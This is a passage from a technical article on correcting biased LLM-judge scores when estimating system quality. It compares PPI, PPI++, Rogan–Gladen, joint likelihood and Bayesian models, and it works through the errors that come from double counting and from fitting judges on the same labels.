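The same calculation updates the judge's error rates. Accepted correct outputs make up 0.659 × 0.837 = 55.2% of the total, so sensitivity is 0.552/0.620 = 0.890, compared with 0.897 from the labels alone. Specificity rises from 0.703 to 0.718. For the judge in the running example, the unlabelled scores reduce the standard error of sensitivity from 0.027 to 0.025 and of specificity from 0.051 to 0.043.

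The joint estimates are more precise, but their errors are no longer uncorrelated, because the unlabelled scores depend on all three unknowns. In the running example, the error in θ̂ has a correlation of about −0.33 with the error in q̂1 and about 0.44 with the error in q̂0. Anyone who uses all three estimates in a further calculation needs these correlations as well as the standard errors.

Three parameters are enough to describe any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables, so the model doesn't require the judge to be equally reliable on every input. If the labelled outputs are a random sample of one system's outputs, q1 and q0 are the judge's average rates on that system, and the same averages apply to the unlabelled outputs. The model does require a judge that was fixed beforehand instead of tuned on these labels.

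### The efficient estimator

Chen and colleagues reach the same answer by another route, which also works for graded scores. Let μ(F) be the average human label among outputs to which the judge gives score F, and let μ̂(F) be an estimate of it from the calibration set. Their efficient estimator is

θ̂ = (mean of μ̂(F), scored set) + (mean of Y − μ̂(F), calibration set).

The second term corrects the predictions by their average error on the labelled items.

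With yes-or-no verdicts, this correction is exactly zero. The prediction for each of the 135 labelled outputs that the judge accepted is 113/135, so the predictions for that group add up to 113, the number of correct outputs in it. The prediction for each of the 65 rejected outputs is 13/65, and these add up to 13, which is also the number of correct outputs in that group. The calibration errors therefore cancel within each group, leaving the maximum likelihood estimate, 0.620. The correction matters when the predictions come from elsewhere, such as a different data set or a fitted curve that doesn't pass through the group averages.

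The estimator also matches PPI++ with the best weight. Since F is either 0 or 1, μ̂(F) is a straight line whose slope is 0.837 − 0.200 = 0.637, the value of s in this sample. Substituting the line into the formula gives

θ̂ = 0.63 + 0.637 × (0.659 − 0.675) = 0.620,

which is the formula for a weighted estimate with the judge's mean taken over the whole scored set. Chen and colleagues prove that the efficient estimator, maximum likelihood and best-weighted PPI++ have the same variance in large samples. The first two, in fact, give identical point estimates for yes-or-no data whenever the labelled set includes both correct and incorrect outputs and both accepted and rejected ones.

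"Efficient" here means that no well-behaved estimator using only these labels and scores has a smaller variance in large samples. The variance formula of Chen and colleagues simplifies to

Var(Y)/m × [1 − (n/N) × r²],

where r² is the squared correlation between human label and verdict. In the running example r² is 0.385, so the variance is 0.0012 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.385) = 0.00083 and the standard error is 0.029. An evaluator without a judge would need about 289 human labels for the same precision, so the judge is worth 89 extra labels. Scoring more outputs would add little: with unlimited judge scores, the standard error would still be 0.027.

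The bracket is never greater than 1, so in large samples the efficient estimator is at least as precise as the human-only estimate, no matter how poor the judge is. PPI and Rogan–Gladen can be less precise than the human-only estimate when the judge is poor. On the made-up draw, the efficient estimate is 62.0%, with a 95% interval from 56.4% to 67.6%.

When the judge gives more than two grades, the efficient estimator can learn a separate average human label for each grade, while PPI++ still fits a single slope. In the three-grade simulation by Chen and colleagues, every corrected method had coverage close to the intended 90%. But as the top grade's average human score rose from 3 to 9, making the relationship less linear, the methods that learned its shape gave narrower intervals than PPI++. The variance formula implies intervals about a third narrower in the most extreme case with 5% of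 items labelled. If the judge has many possible scores, the estimator must fit a curve instead of separate averages, and fitting a flexible curve to the same labels introduces other risks.

### Simulations and a test on Chatbot Arena

The main simulation by Chen and colleagues used data sets of 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled about 1%, 5% or 10% (20, 100 or 200). System quality ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity were each set to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. For every combination, they drew 1,000 data sets and computed 90% intervals. The published results cover the judges with equal sensitivity and specificity.

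The raw judge score was badly biased except near θ = 0.5. For example, the formula for p gives a score of 42% to a system that is right 10% of the time if both of the judge's rates are 0.6. The corrected estimators had almost no bias, except Rogan–Gladen, which had considerable bias with 1% labelled. With 20 labels, the smaller class may contain only about three outputs, and Chen and colleagues put the typical error in the judge's rate for that class at 0.3. Rogan–Gladen then divides by a number that could easily be near zero.

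Coverage was close to 90% for all the corrected methods, and higher for Rogan–Gladen when there were few labels. Interval widths differed much more. The efficient estimator and PPI++ had the narrowest intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. The maximum likelihood intervals were slightly wider, probably because of how the standard errors were calculated, since the point estimates are normally identical. With both rates at 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the narrowest ones.

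The gain over PPI depends on how accurate the judge is. When both rates are 0.8, θ = 0.5 and 10% of outputs are labelled, the efficient interval is only 14% narrower than PPI's, according to the large-sample formulas. The simulation also doesn't include a human-only estimate. By the same formulas, the efficient interval would be at most 2% narrower than the human-only interval when both rates are 0.6, and at most 20% narrower when both are 0.8. Much of the advantage over PPI and Rogan–Gladen therefore comes from giving a weak judge little weight.

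Chen and colleagues then used human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash (493 votes), Gemini 2.5 Pro (414) and Qwen3-235B (494). GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same pairs of answers. In each of 1,000 random splits, the estimators used 10% of the human votes and had only the judge's verdicts for the other 90%. The true value was Claude's win rate over all the human votes in each comparison, which was 52.3% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 49.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 45.1% against Qwen3-235B.

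| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient, maximum likelihood, PPI++ | Close to 90% | 0.27–0.30 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 0.76–0.96 |

The raw judge score had 0% coverage in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing, but nearly 100% for GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the judge's errors happened to cancel. Rogan–Gladen had 100% coverage because its intervals were wide enough to include most of the possible win rates.

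This is good evidence that joint estimation avoids the damage a weak judge can do to PPI and Rogan–Gladen, but it doesn't show that these judges were worth using. Ten per cent of the votes is between 41 and 49 labels. By the normal approximation, those labels alone would give a 90% interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide, which is narrower than any in the table. With the judges' measured error rates, the large-sample formula predicts that adding the judges would make the interval only 1% to 10% narrower than the human-only one. The intervals in the table don't show even that reduction, perhaps because of how they were constructed.

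Chen and colleagues also prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that beats guessing. In a lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML, they more cautiously call the PPI-style approach "often, though not always" more reliable. The proof assumes a random calibration set. PPI and the joint likelihood with its θ terms both need one, but Rogan–Gladen does not.

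### Earlier Bayesian models

Von Däniken and colleagues used the same annotations to estimate both system quality and metric errors before Chen and colleagues did. In 2022, they built a three-step Bayesian model with the same three unknowns. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior.

1. Starting from a flat prior on θ, the human labels give a posterior that peaks at the share of correct outputs.
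2. The outputs with both a human label and a metric rating give similar posteriors for q1 and q0.
3. The posterior for θ becomes the prior for an update on the number of outputs that the metric accepts. This step averages over all plausible values of q1 and q0, so the uncertainty about the metric's errors carries over into the result.

If the metric ratings in step 3 all belong to unlabelled outputs and the priors are flat, multiplying the pieces together gives exactly the joint likelihood. Using a label in both step 1 and step 2 is then valid, because step 1 uses P(Y) and step 2 uses P(F given Y). Von Däniken and colleagues did this for a practical reason: they found that a metric's error rates vary between translation systems, so labels on one system are a poor guide to the metric's errors on another.

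Their WMT21 showcase covers English-to-German news translations. An output counted as correct only if the expert annotators found no mistakes in it. Besides the 527 human labels, each system had 1,000 ratings from each metric. They also used the human labels to turn each metric's numerical scores into verdicts, choosing the cut-off that made the metric's sensitivity and specificity as equal as possible.

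The metrics added little to the human labels. BleuRT, a trained metric and the best of those tested, had a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.6. For SacreBLEU, a version of the word-overlap metric BLEU, they were about 0.52, close to guessing. With 527 labels and 1,000 ratings per system, the model could reliably detect a difference between two systems as small as 5.6 percentage points, whichever metric it used, compared with 5.7 points using the human labels alone.

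Von Däniken and colleagues also tried a "low-cost scenario" with 100 human labels per system. With those labels alone, the posterior probability that Facebook AI's system was better than Huawei's was 0.904. It rose to 0.918 with the SacreBLEU ratings and 0.933 with the BleuRT ratings, both below the 0.975 they required. This comparison overstates how much the metrics help, because the estimates of their error rates still used all 527 labels. A team with only 100 labels would have much less precise estimates of those rates.

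### Where the models can count a score twice

A footnote in the 2022 paper allows the human-rated outputs to be among the metric-rated ones. The appendix also says this reuse is possible in many cases, but that its effect on the estimate is unclear and left to future work. The derivation multiplies the probability of the human count by the probability of the metric count, which is valid only if the two counts are independent for a given θ, and they aren't when some of the same outputs are included in both.

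The WMT21 showcase probably has this problem. Von Däniken and colleagues report 1,000 metric ratings per system and do not mention removing the 527 labelled translations. Von Däniken explains in a later master's thesis on the same model, *Quis metietur ipsos metitores?* (2023), that every output in the translation and dialogue data sets had a metric rating, so the labelled outputs were a subset of the rated ones. If the 2022 calculation used all 1,000 ratings, 527 of them were used twice, once in the metric's error rates and once in its acceptance count.

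The thesis also gives the solution, which is to keep using the human labels to estimate θ but leave the labelled outputs out of the metric-only count. Once an output's human label is known, the metric's verdict on it is evidence only about the metric. Counting that verdict again in the acceptance rate treats the output as a new, unlabelled one.

*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) also contains the warning, and extends the model to comparisons between two systems. Each comparison ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so a 3 × 3 matrix of error probabilities replaces sensitivity and specificity. An appendix divides the test inputs into those with both kinds of rating (the paired inputs), those with only a metric rating and those with only a human rating. It allows the human ratings of the paired inputs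 to be reused, but not their metric ratings. However, the algorithm in the main text takes its counts from the full set of metric ratings, which under the evaluation protocol covers every input. Someone who implemented the algorithm without reading the appendix would count the metric ratings of the paired inputs twice.

Deriu and colleagues tested the model on chatbots, summaries and WMT21 translations. Used without correction, the metrics agreed with the full human evaluation on only about half of the system pairs. The protocol collects human labels in batches and stops collecting them for a pair once the model shows a significant difference. It agreed with the full evaluation on about 90% of pairs for chatbots and for the relevance of summaries, and on 65% for translations. It never reversed a significant human preference.

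The protocol also needed about half of the human annotations or fewer, but most of the saving came from stopping early. On WMT21, it used 34% of the annotations with human labels alone and 33% to 34% with a metric. The metrics helped more with chatbots, reducing the share from 59% to between 49% and 53%.

In the other 35% of translation pairs, the protocol found a difference and the full human evaluation did not. A likely cause is that the protocol tests for significance after every batch and stops at the first positive result, which gives chance differences many opportunities to pass. Deriu and colleagues suggest instead that the extra metric ratings made smaller differences detectable, but that can't be the main explanation, because the rate was also 35% when the protocol used human labels alone.

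### The cost of double counting

Suppose the evaluator correctly enters the m labelled pairs, but then adds the judge's scores on all N items as if they were N further outputs. The estimate has the same form as before, except that the judge's weight falls from s to s × N/(N + m). This is between 0 and s, the range in which the usual variance formula for overlapping sets gives too small a value. The missing variance is

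2 × r² × Var(Y) × m/(N + m)².

In the running example, this is 0.000026, about 3% of the true variance of 0.00084. The point estimate on the made-up draw changes only from 0.620 to 0.622. The error becomes serious when the judge is good and people have labelled much of the scored set.

| Labelled items / scored items | Squared correlation | Stated standard error / true one | Coverage of a 95% interval |
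|---|---|---|---|
| 200 / 1,000 (running example) | 0.39 | 98% | 95% |
| 527 / 1,000 (WMT21 with BleuRT) | 0.04 | Over 99% | 95% |
| 527 / 1,000 (a strong metric) | 0.80 | 85% | 90% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 (a strong metric) | 0.80 | 77% | 87% |

In the last row, the estimate is just the human average. Its variance is Var(Y)/m, but the model calculates it as Var(Y)/m × (1 − 0.8/2), as if there were as many extra outputs as labelled ones. The reported standard error is therefore 77% (√0.6) of the true one.

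On WMT21, double counting would have done almost no harm, because BleuRT was too weak for its ratings to affect the result much. The risk was also fairly low for the chatbot and summary data used by Deriu and colleagues, because only about 5% and 1% of the metric-rated comparisons had human labels. In their translation data 50% had them, so double counting would have caused a serious error if the metric had been much better.

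Correcting the likelihood takes one subtraction. Let K be the number of accepted outputs in the whole scored set and a the number accepted among the labelled ones. The labelled part stays as it was, and the unlabelled part becomes

(K − a) log p + (N − m − K + a) log(1 − p).

In the made-up draw, subtracting the labelled outputs leaves K − a = 659 − 135 = 524 accepted outputs out of 1,000 − 200 = 800. The same correction works in the Bayesian models, which use these figures as the metric-only count, while the human labels still inform θ, q1 and q0. For win, draw and loss ratings, the evaluator subtracts the labelled comparisons from each of the three counts.

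Combining several metrics can also double-count evidence, even after the labelled outputs are removed. Von Däniken and colleagues suggest using the posterior from one metric as the prior for the next. This treats the metrics' ratings as independent evidence about θ, although all the metrics may have rated the same outputs and may make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, if someone entered the running example's judge twice under different names, the model would report a standard error of 0.025 when the true one is 0.031, and a 95% interval would cover the true value about 89% of the time.

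To combine two yes-or-no judges safely, an evaluator can treat their verdicts as one score with four possible values: both accept, both reject, only the first accepts, or only the second accepts. The efficient estimator estimates the share of correct outputs for each value and averages those shares over the whole scored set, as before. Two identical judges would never disagree, so adding the second would change neither the estimate nor its stated precision.

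## Choosing the judge's weight from the same labels

In large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is never less precise than the human-only estimate, but evaluators usually estimate that weight from the same labels they use to estimate the mean. With few labels, this reuse adds a small bias and makes the stated standard error too low. A weak judge can then make the estimate less precise than one from the labels alone, even though the reported interval gets narrower.

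### How PPI++ estimates the weight

The best weight is s/(1 + m/n). PPI++ estimates s by dividing the covariance of the human label Y and the judge's score F, computed on the calibration set, by the variance of F over all the scored items. In the made-up draw, the covariance is 0.140 and the variance is 0.225, so the estimate of s is 0.62. Dividing it by 1.25, the value of 1 + m/n, gives the weight of 0.50 used earlier.

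Mani and colleagues mostly study the case where the scored set is so large that the judge's acceptance rate p and the variance of its scores are effectively known. The factor 1 + m/n is then 1, and the best weight is the slope s, so the covariance is the only unknown part of the weight. The calculations below use the same assumption except where noted.

### The large-sample guarantee

In the PPI++ paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that as the number of labels grows, the estimate with λ̂ has the same limiting distribution as the estimate with the best weight. An error in λ̂ changes the estimate by that error times the gap between the judge's two means. Both the error and the gap shrink in proportion to 1/√m, so their product shrinks in proportion to 1/m, faster than the standard error.

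For the running example's judge and 200 labels, the typical error in λ̂ is 0.065 and the typical gap is 0.033. Their product is about 0.002, compared with a standard error of 0.027. With 20 labels, the typical error is 0.21 and the typical gap is 0.11. Their product is then 0.023, more than a quarter of the standard error of 0.086.

The abstract of the PPI++ paper nevertheless says that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals". In the paper's simulations of estimating a mean, the labels were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each prediction was the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 2. PPI++ was "essentially never worse" than either PPI or the human-only estimate. But even the noisiest predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the labels, enough to help with as few as eight labels by the thresholds given below, so the simulations provide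 little evidence about weak judges. Each setting also had only 100 trials, which gives an estimated coverage near 90% a standard error of three percentage points, so the simulations could easily miss a modest loss of coverage.

### The bias for yes-or-no verdicts

With a fixed weight, PPI++ is unbiased, because the gap between the judge's two means averages out to zero. If the weight comes from the same labels, it can be systematically larger when the gap is positive than when it is negative. Mani and colleagues give the exact bias, which in the notation used here is

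[2p × Cov(Y, F) − Cov(Y, F²)] / [m × Var(F)].

A yes-or-no verdict is 0 or 1, so F² = F and the two covariances are equal. The numerator becomes −(1 − 2p) × Cov(Y, F), and dividing the covariance by Var(F) gives the slope. The bias is therefore

−(1 − 2p)s/m.

In the running example, p = 0.66 and s = 0.64, so the bias is 0.205/m, which is 0.004 with 50 labels and 0.001 with 200.

The bias can be seen by comparing two batches of 50 labels. In the first, the judge accepts 59.3% of outputs, one standard deviation below its overall rate of 66%. Verdicts vary more when the acceptance rate is nearer 50%, so the covariance in this batch tends to be large, and the weight is about 0.69. The formula raises the estimate by 0.046. In the second, the acceptance rate is one standard deviation above the overall rate, the weight is about 0.57, and the formula lowers the estimate by 0.038. The two corrections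 average +0.004 instead of zero.

The bias is zero when the judge accepts exactly half of the outputs, and it never exceeds 1/m. With 50 labels, it is about 7% of the standard error in the running example, which lowers coverage by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The bias matters more when many small evaluations are averaged. Across 100 independent tasks, each with 20 labels and a judge like this one, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.009, but the bias stays at 0.010.

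### Why the stated variance is too low

The usual variance formula treats λ̂ as if someone had fixed it in advance. With the estimated weight, the formula for the stated variance simplifies to

[estimated Var(Y) − (estimated covariance)² / Var(F)] / m.

Mani and colleagues point out that this stated variance is always below that of the human-only estimate, because the formula subtracts a square. If a judge guesses at random, its true covariance with the human labels is zero, but the covariance in a sample of 20 is almost never exactly zero, so the formula still shows a gain. A narrower PPI++ interval is therefore not evidence that the judge helped.

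Software often calculates the variance of Y − λ̂F directly from the labelled items, as the algorithm in the PPI++ paper does. Mani and colleagues show that the calculated variance is still below the human-only variance unless the judge's scores vary more than twice as much in the calibration set as in the population. In the running example, the judge's scores cannot vary that much with 20 labels.

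For Gaussian (normally distributed) labels and scores, one can calculate the whole discrepancy. Let r be the correlation between human label and judge score. Errors in the estimated covariance raise the true variance by

L = Var(Y) × (1 + r²) / [m(m − 1)]

above the variance with the best weight. On average, the stated variance is below that ideal variance by the same L, because squaring a noisy covariance makes it too large on average. The stated variance is thus too low by 2L. With 20 labels and a useless judge, the true variance is 5% higher than the human-only variance, while the stated one is 5% lower on average.

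The discrepancy is smaller for the yes-or-no labels in the running example. With 20 labels, a large-sample expansion gives a true standard error of about 0.090 and a stated one of about 0.083. Under the normal approximation, a nominal 95% interval then covers the true value about 93% of the time. With 200 labels, the stated standard error is within 1% of the true one.

### Two-fold cross-fitting and its exact variance

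Cross-fitting removes the dependence between the weight and the mean. Mani and colleagues analyse a two-fold version, which uses each half of the labels to choose the weight for the other half's estimate. Each weight is independent of the labels it is applied to, so the average of the two estimates is unbiased for any distribution.

Every label still contributes to the mean, but each weight comes from only m/2 labels and is therefore noisier. The exact variance is the sum of four terms:

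1. Var(Y)/m, the variance of the human-only estimate.
2. −Cov(Y, F)² / [m × Var(F)], the gain from the judge.
3. +E / [m × Var(F)], the loss from estimating the covariance, where E is the average squared error of a covariance estimated from m/2 labels.
4. +2(1 − 2p)²s²/m² for yes-or-no verdicts, because the two half-estimates are slightly correlated.

If E is larger than the squared covariance, the loss exceeds the gain and cross-fit PPI++ is worse than the human-only estimate. This happens when the standard error of the weight is larger than the best weight.

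E depends on how often unusual labels and unusual scores occur together, so Mani and colleagues derive it for any distribution with finite fourth moments. For k labels it can be written as

E = [M − Cov(Y, F)²]/k + [Cov(Y, F)² + Var(Y) × Var(F)]/[k(k − 1)],

where M is the average of (Y − θ)² × (F − p)². In the running example, M is 0.063. With 20 labels in all, k = 10 and E = 0.0051, well below the squared covariance of 0.0207. The four terms are 0.0120, −0.0046, 0.0011 and 0.0002, which add up to 0.0087. The table gives the resulting standard errors for this judge.

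| Labels | Human-only | PPI (λ = 1) | PPI++, cross-fit | Best weight, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.059 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.027 |

With 20 labels, estimating the weight by cross-fitting loses 29% of the possible reduction in variance, and PPI++ is barely better than PPI, which needs no estimated weight. The loss is 11% with 50 labels and under 3% with 200.

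### How good the judge has to be

For Gaussian data, the variance takes the same form with and without cross-fitting:

Var(Y)/m × [1 + 1/(k − 1) − r² × (k − 2)/(k − 1)].

PPI++ beats the human-only estimate when the size of the correlation exceeds 1/√(k − 2), where k is the number of labels used to choose each weight. With m labels in total, k is m for a single sample and m/2 for two-fold cross-fitting, so the thresholds are 1/√(m − 2) and 1/√(m/2 − 2). (Mani and colleagues write n instead of m.) With 20 labels the thresholds are 0.24 and 0.35, so splitting the labels requires a stronger correlation. Solving for m gives the smallest number of labels at which PPI++ helps for a given correlation.

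| Correlation of judge and human label | Labels needed, single sample | Labels needed, two-fold cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 103 | 206 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

Limiting the number of judge scores barely changes the single-sample threshold. With 200 labels and 800 unlabelled outputs, it is still 0.071 to three decimal places.

Some judges in use are close to these limits. In the Chatbot Arena test by Chen and colleagues, the weakest judge had a J of 0.14, which implies a correlation of about 0.14 if the judge preferred each side about equally often. The test used 41 to 49 labels, for which the single-sample threshold is about 0.15 to 0.16, so that judge probably made the estimate slightly worse.

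However, the harm to the estimate is small. With 20 labels and a useless judge, the standard error rises by less than 3% with a single sample and by about 5% with cross-fitting. Understating the uncertainty is usually the more serious problem.

The large-sample guarantee is a good guide when m is many times 1/r². *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that large-sample formulas closely matched simulated power and sample sizes, but differed noticeably below 20 labels. For a weak judge, the exact formulas still matter well above 20 labels.

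### Tests on protein and galaxy data

Mani and colleagues tested both versions on two data sets from the PPI++ experiments, but with fewer than 50 labels. One pairs predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, with yes-or-no labels for whether a region of a protein is disordered. The other contains galaxy images and is used to estimate the share of galaxies that are spiral. For each number of labels, they drew 50,000 random samples, treated the remaining data as unlabelled, and took the mean of the full data set as the truth. They also simulated weaker predictors by setting the true and false positive rates.

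The original AlphaFold predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels, but cross-fit PPI++ still needed at least 20 labels to have a lower mean squared error than the human-only estimate, and the single-sample version needed at least 10. On the galaxy data they needed 12 and 6. For a correlation of 0.81, the Gaussian rule gives 8 and 4, less than half the number needed on the protein data. Anyone evaluating a system with yes-or-no labels should treat the rule as a rough minimum and use the exact variance where possible.

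The single-sample version tended to have the lower mean squared error, but its intervals were too narrow. With 20 labels and the original AlphaFold predictions, its coverage was 87%, lower than for the cross-fit and human-only intervals. The Gaussian formulas also imply about 87% coverage for a nominal 95% interval at this correlation. When Mani and colleagues weakened the predictions to a correlation of 0.48, both PPI++ intervals widened. The cross-fit interval then had the same coverage as the human-only interval, but the single-sample interval's coverage was still lower. The galaxy data showed the same pattern.

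With 50,000 draws, chance can't explain these differences. The judges here were image and protein models, but the formulas depend only on the joint distribution of labels and scores, so the results should carry over to an LLM judge with similar error rates.

### Earlier work on control variates

The same problem arose decades ago in computer simulation. Someone who simulates a queue to estimate the average waiting time may know the true average service time. If service times in a run are longer than that average, the analyst can adjust the estimated waiting time downwards, but has to choose how strongly to adjust. The service time is called a control variate. In PPI++, the judge's score is the control variate, and its average over the scored set is used in place of the known mean.

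*A Perspective on the Use of Control Variables to Increase the Efficiency* (Lavenberg and Welch, 1981) surveys the practical problems of the method. For Gaussian data, estimating the coefficient by ordinary regression multiplies the ideal variance by (m − 2)/(m − 3). The resulting variance is below the human-only variance exactly when the correlation exceeds 1/√(m − 2). Mani and colleagues credit Lavenberg and Welch with this inflation factor, so the single-sample threshold Mani and colleagues give is an old result. Their main contribution is the exact variance for non-Gaussian data.

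Nelson observed in *Control Variate Remedies* (1990) that most of the theory assumed normal data. Mani and colleagues cite this paper for using sample splitting to remedy both the bias and the overly optimistic variance. Avramidis and Wilson developed a version of sample splitting with an asymptotically exact confidence interval in *A splitting scheme for control variates* (1993).

Five years before PPI++, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied the method to text generation in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They used automatic metrics as control variates for human judgements of summaries and answers to questions. They rescaled the metric to mean 0 and variance 1, estimated its covariance with the human judgements, and used this covariance as the metric's weight in an estimate from the same judgements. They proved that the resulting bias is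 of order 1/m and noted that it soon becomes negligible beside the standard deviation, which shrinks as 1/√m. They did not study how estimating the weight affects the variance in small samples.

In their tests on about 10,000 human judgements, the metrics reduced the number of labels needed by only 7% to 13%, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.27 to 0.36 with a single human judgement. By the Gaussian thresholds, such metrics would start to help at about 10 to 16 labels with a single sample, or 20 to 32 with cross-fitting. The correlations were low partly because annotators disagreed with one another, which limits the correlation even for a metric that perfectly predicts the average human judgement.

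### Choosing among the alternatives

The simplest alternative is to fix λ before looking at the labels. As Gao and colleagues note, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and the ordinary variance formula applies. A poor choice only reduces precision, adding (λ − s)² × Var(F)/m to the variance. In the running example, a guess of 0.5 instead of 0.64 raises the variance by 3%. With 20 labels, any fixed weight between about 0.4 and 0.9 gives more precision than a single-sample estimate of the weight, and any from 0.3 to 0.98 gives more than cross-fitting. With 200 labels, the guess has to be within about 0.1 of the best weight to give more precision than cross-fitting.

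Labels from a pilot study or a previous version of the system can give a better guess at the weight, one that is independent of the new labels. However, the best weight changes with the system, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. For a system that is right 90% of the time, the running example's judge has a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.64. Using the old weight of 0.64 would still give a variance 16% below the human-only one, about two thirds of the possible reduction, and would add no bias.

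An evaluator without a usable guess can keep all the labels together and correct the variance. Ordinary regression provides a standard way to do this. The slope comes entirely from the calibration set, including the variance of F. With yes-or-no verdicts, this gives the estimate based on group averages from the previous section, which is unbiased as long as the labels include both accepted and rejected outputs. Its variance is

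(residual variance) × [1/m + (p − labelled acceptance rate)²/SS],

where SS is the sum of squared deviations of the judge's labelled scores from their mean. The residual variance divides by m − 2, and the interval uses the t distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom. If the scored set is not very large, the evaluator also adds s² × Var(F)/N.

Suppose people label 20 outputs, 13 correct and 7 incorrect, and the judge accepts 12 of the correct ones and 2 of the incorrect ones. The judge also accepts 66% of a very large set of outputs. Both single-sample PPI++ and the regression method estimate system quality at 62%. The usual PPI++ interval extends 16 points on either side of that estimate, and the regression interval extends 18. The regression interval is exact for Gaussian data and approximate for yes-or-no labels.

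Results for a harder problem suggest that correcting the variance can work as well as cross-fitting. Lee and Kim used 200 labels to fit a whole prediction function instead of a single weight. Without either method, the 95% interval covered the true value 87.1% of the time. Coverage was 94.0% with cross-fitting and 94.2% with a variance correction, which also gave an interval about 5% shorter than the cross-fit one.

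Cross-fitting is a good choice when the judge gives graded scores or when even a small bias matters, as in an average over many tasks. The variance of Y − λ̂F in each half, computed with the weight from the other half, gives a reliable measure of the uncertainty. It omits only the small correlation between the half-estimates, which accounts for about 2% of the variance in the running example with 20 labels. Using more than two folds leaves more labels for fitting each weight and should reduce the loss from splitting, though the exact formulas of Mani and colleagues cover only two folds.

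With 200 labels and a judge like the one in the running example, all of these options except a poorly chosen fixed weight give nearly the same answer. With 20 to 50 labels, a sensible weight fixed in advance is usually best, and the regression interval is a good fallback. If the expected correlation between the judge and the human labels is below the relevant threshold, the human-only estimate is safer.

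That decision should also come before anyone looks at the labels. Mani and colleagues suggest writing down plausible ranges for the judge's acceptance rate and for how often its acceptances and its rejections are correct, then calculating which method has the lowest variance. In their example, no method was best throughout the plausible range with 20 labels, but PPI++ was with 50. Choosing the method with the narrowest interval on the actual labels would use those labels again and favour whichever method most understated its uncertainty.

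## Training or calibrating the judge on the same labels

The weight in PPI++ is one number, so choosing it from the labels does limited harm. People also use labels to build the judge, by fine-tuning a model, shaping its prompt or fitting a map from the judge's score to an expected human score. Such a judge tends to agree better with those labels than with new ones. Measuring its error on the same labels makes the error look too small, so part of the judge's bias can stay in the estimate and the stated uncertainty is too low.

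### A judge that memorises its labels

Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and someone fine-tunes a judge on 200 human labels until it reproduces all of them. On new outputs the judge is too lenient and accepts 70%. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's average score on the unlabelled outputs, 0.70, and adds the average difference between label and score on the 200 labelled outputs. That difference is zero because the judge has memorised the labels, so the estimate stays at 0.70 instead of moving towards the true value of 0.60.

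The variance of the measured error is also zero, so the standard error comes only from the variance of the judge's scores on the unlabelled outputs. With 800 unlabelled outputs, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 800), or 0.016, and the 95% interval runs from 67% to 73%. The true value is six standard errors below the estimate. Scoring 80,000 outputs would narrow the interval to 0.3 points on either side of the same wrong estimate.

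The other formulas do no better. Rogan–Gladen also gives 0.70 because the judge's estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 1. PPI++ gives about 0.69 because it puts a large weight on a judge that looks perfect. On 200 newly labeled outputs, the judge would accept about 70% and people about 60%, so PPI would subtract the ten-point difference.

Most judges only partly memorise their training labels. If a judge is ten points too lenient on new outputs but four points too lenient on the outputs it was trained on, correcting it with the training labels removes only four of the ten points.

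Collecting more labels doesn't always help. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2025), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, construct a model that reproduces every label it has seen and makes the best possible predictions on new items, except that they are all too high by 1/√m. This bias vanishes as m grows, but the standard error shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays the same. With four unlabelled items for every labelled one, the bias is 1.6 standard errors, so even an interval of the right width would cover the true value only 63% of the time.

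### Why flexible judges do more damage

The efficient estimator of Chen and colleagues fits a map from the judge's verdicts to the human labels and measures the map's error on the same labels. This is almost harmless with yes-or-no verdicts, because the map is just two average labels, one for accepted outputs and one for rejected outputs. Each average fits the labels it was computed from slightly better than the true average does, but the difference is tiny with about 100 labels per average.

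The difference grows with the number of averages. If an evaluator fits k separate averages to m labels, the variance of its errors is about 1 − k/m times what it would be around the true averages on those labels, and about 1 + k/m times that value on new items. With 200 labels, these factors are 0.99 and 1.01 for two averages, and 0.8 and 1.2 for a judge with 40 equally common grades. For that judge, a nominal 95% interval based on the fitted labels covers the true value about 88% of the time when the scored set is very large.

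Isotonic regression maps judge scores to human scores with a step function that never decreases, and splines use a smooth curve. Both do little harm with thousands of labels, but with 50 they can fit noise in the sample because they use the labels to set both the positions and the heights of the steps or bends.

Ji and colleagues tested increasingly flexible maps in a simulation. The machine's score was a random number between 0 and 1, and the true outcome was a sine function of that score, plus noise. They fitted each map to 500 labels, used 5,000 unlabelled items, and repeated the procedure 200 times. One map was a smooth polynomial, and the others were decision trees, which cut the range of scores into pieces and predict the average outcome in each. A deeper tree can make more cuts, and a tree with no depth limit can give every label its own piece.

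| Map | True standard error, same labels | Reported standard error, same labels | Coverage, same labels | Coverage, cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 0.045 | 0.049 | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Tree, depth 5 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 93% | 95% |
| Tree, depth 10 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 79% | 95% |
| Tree, no depth limit | 0.055 | 0.017 | 44.5% | 94% |

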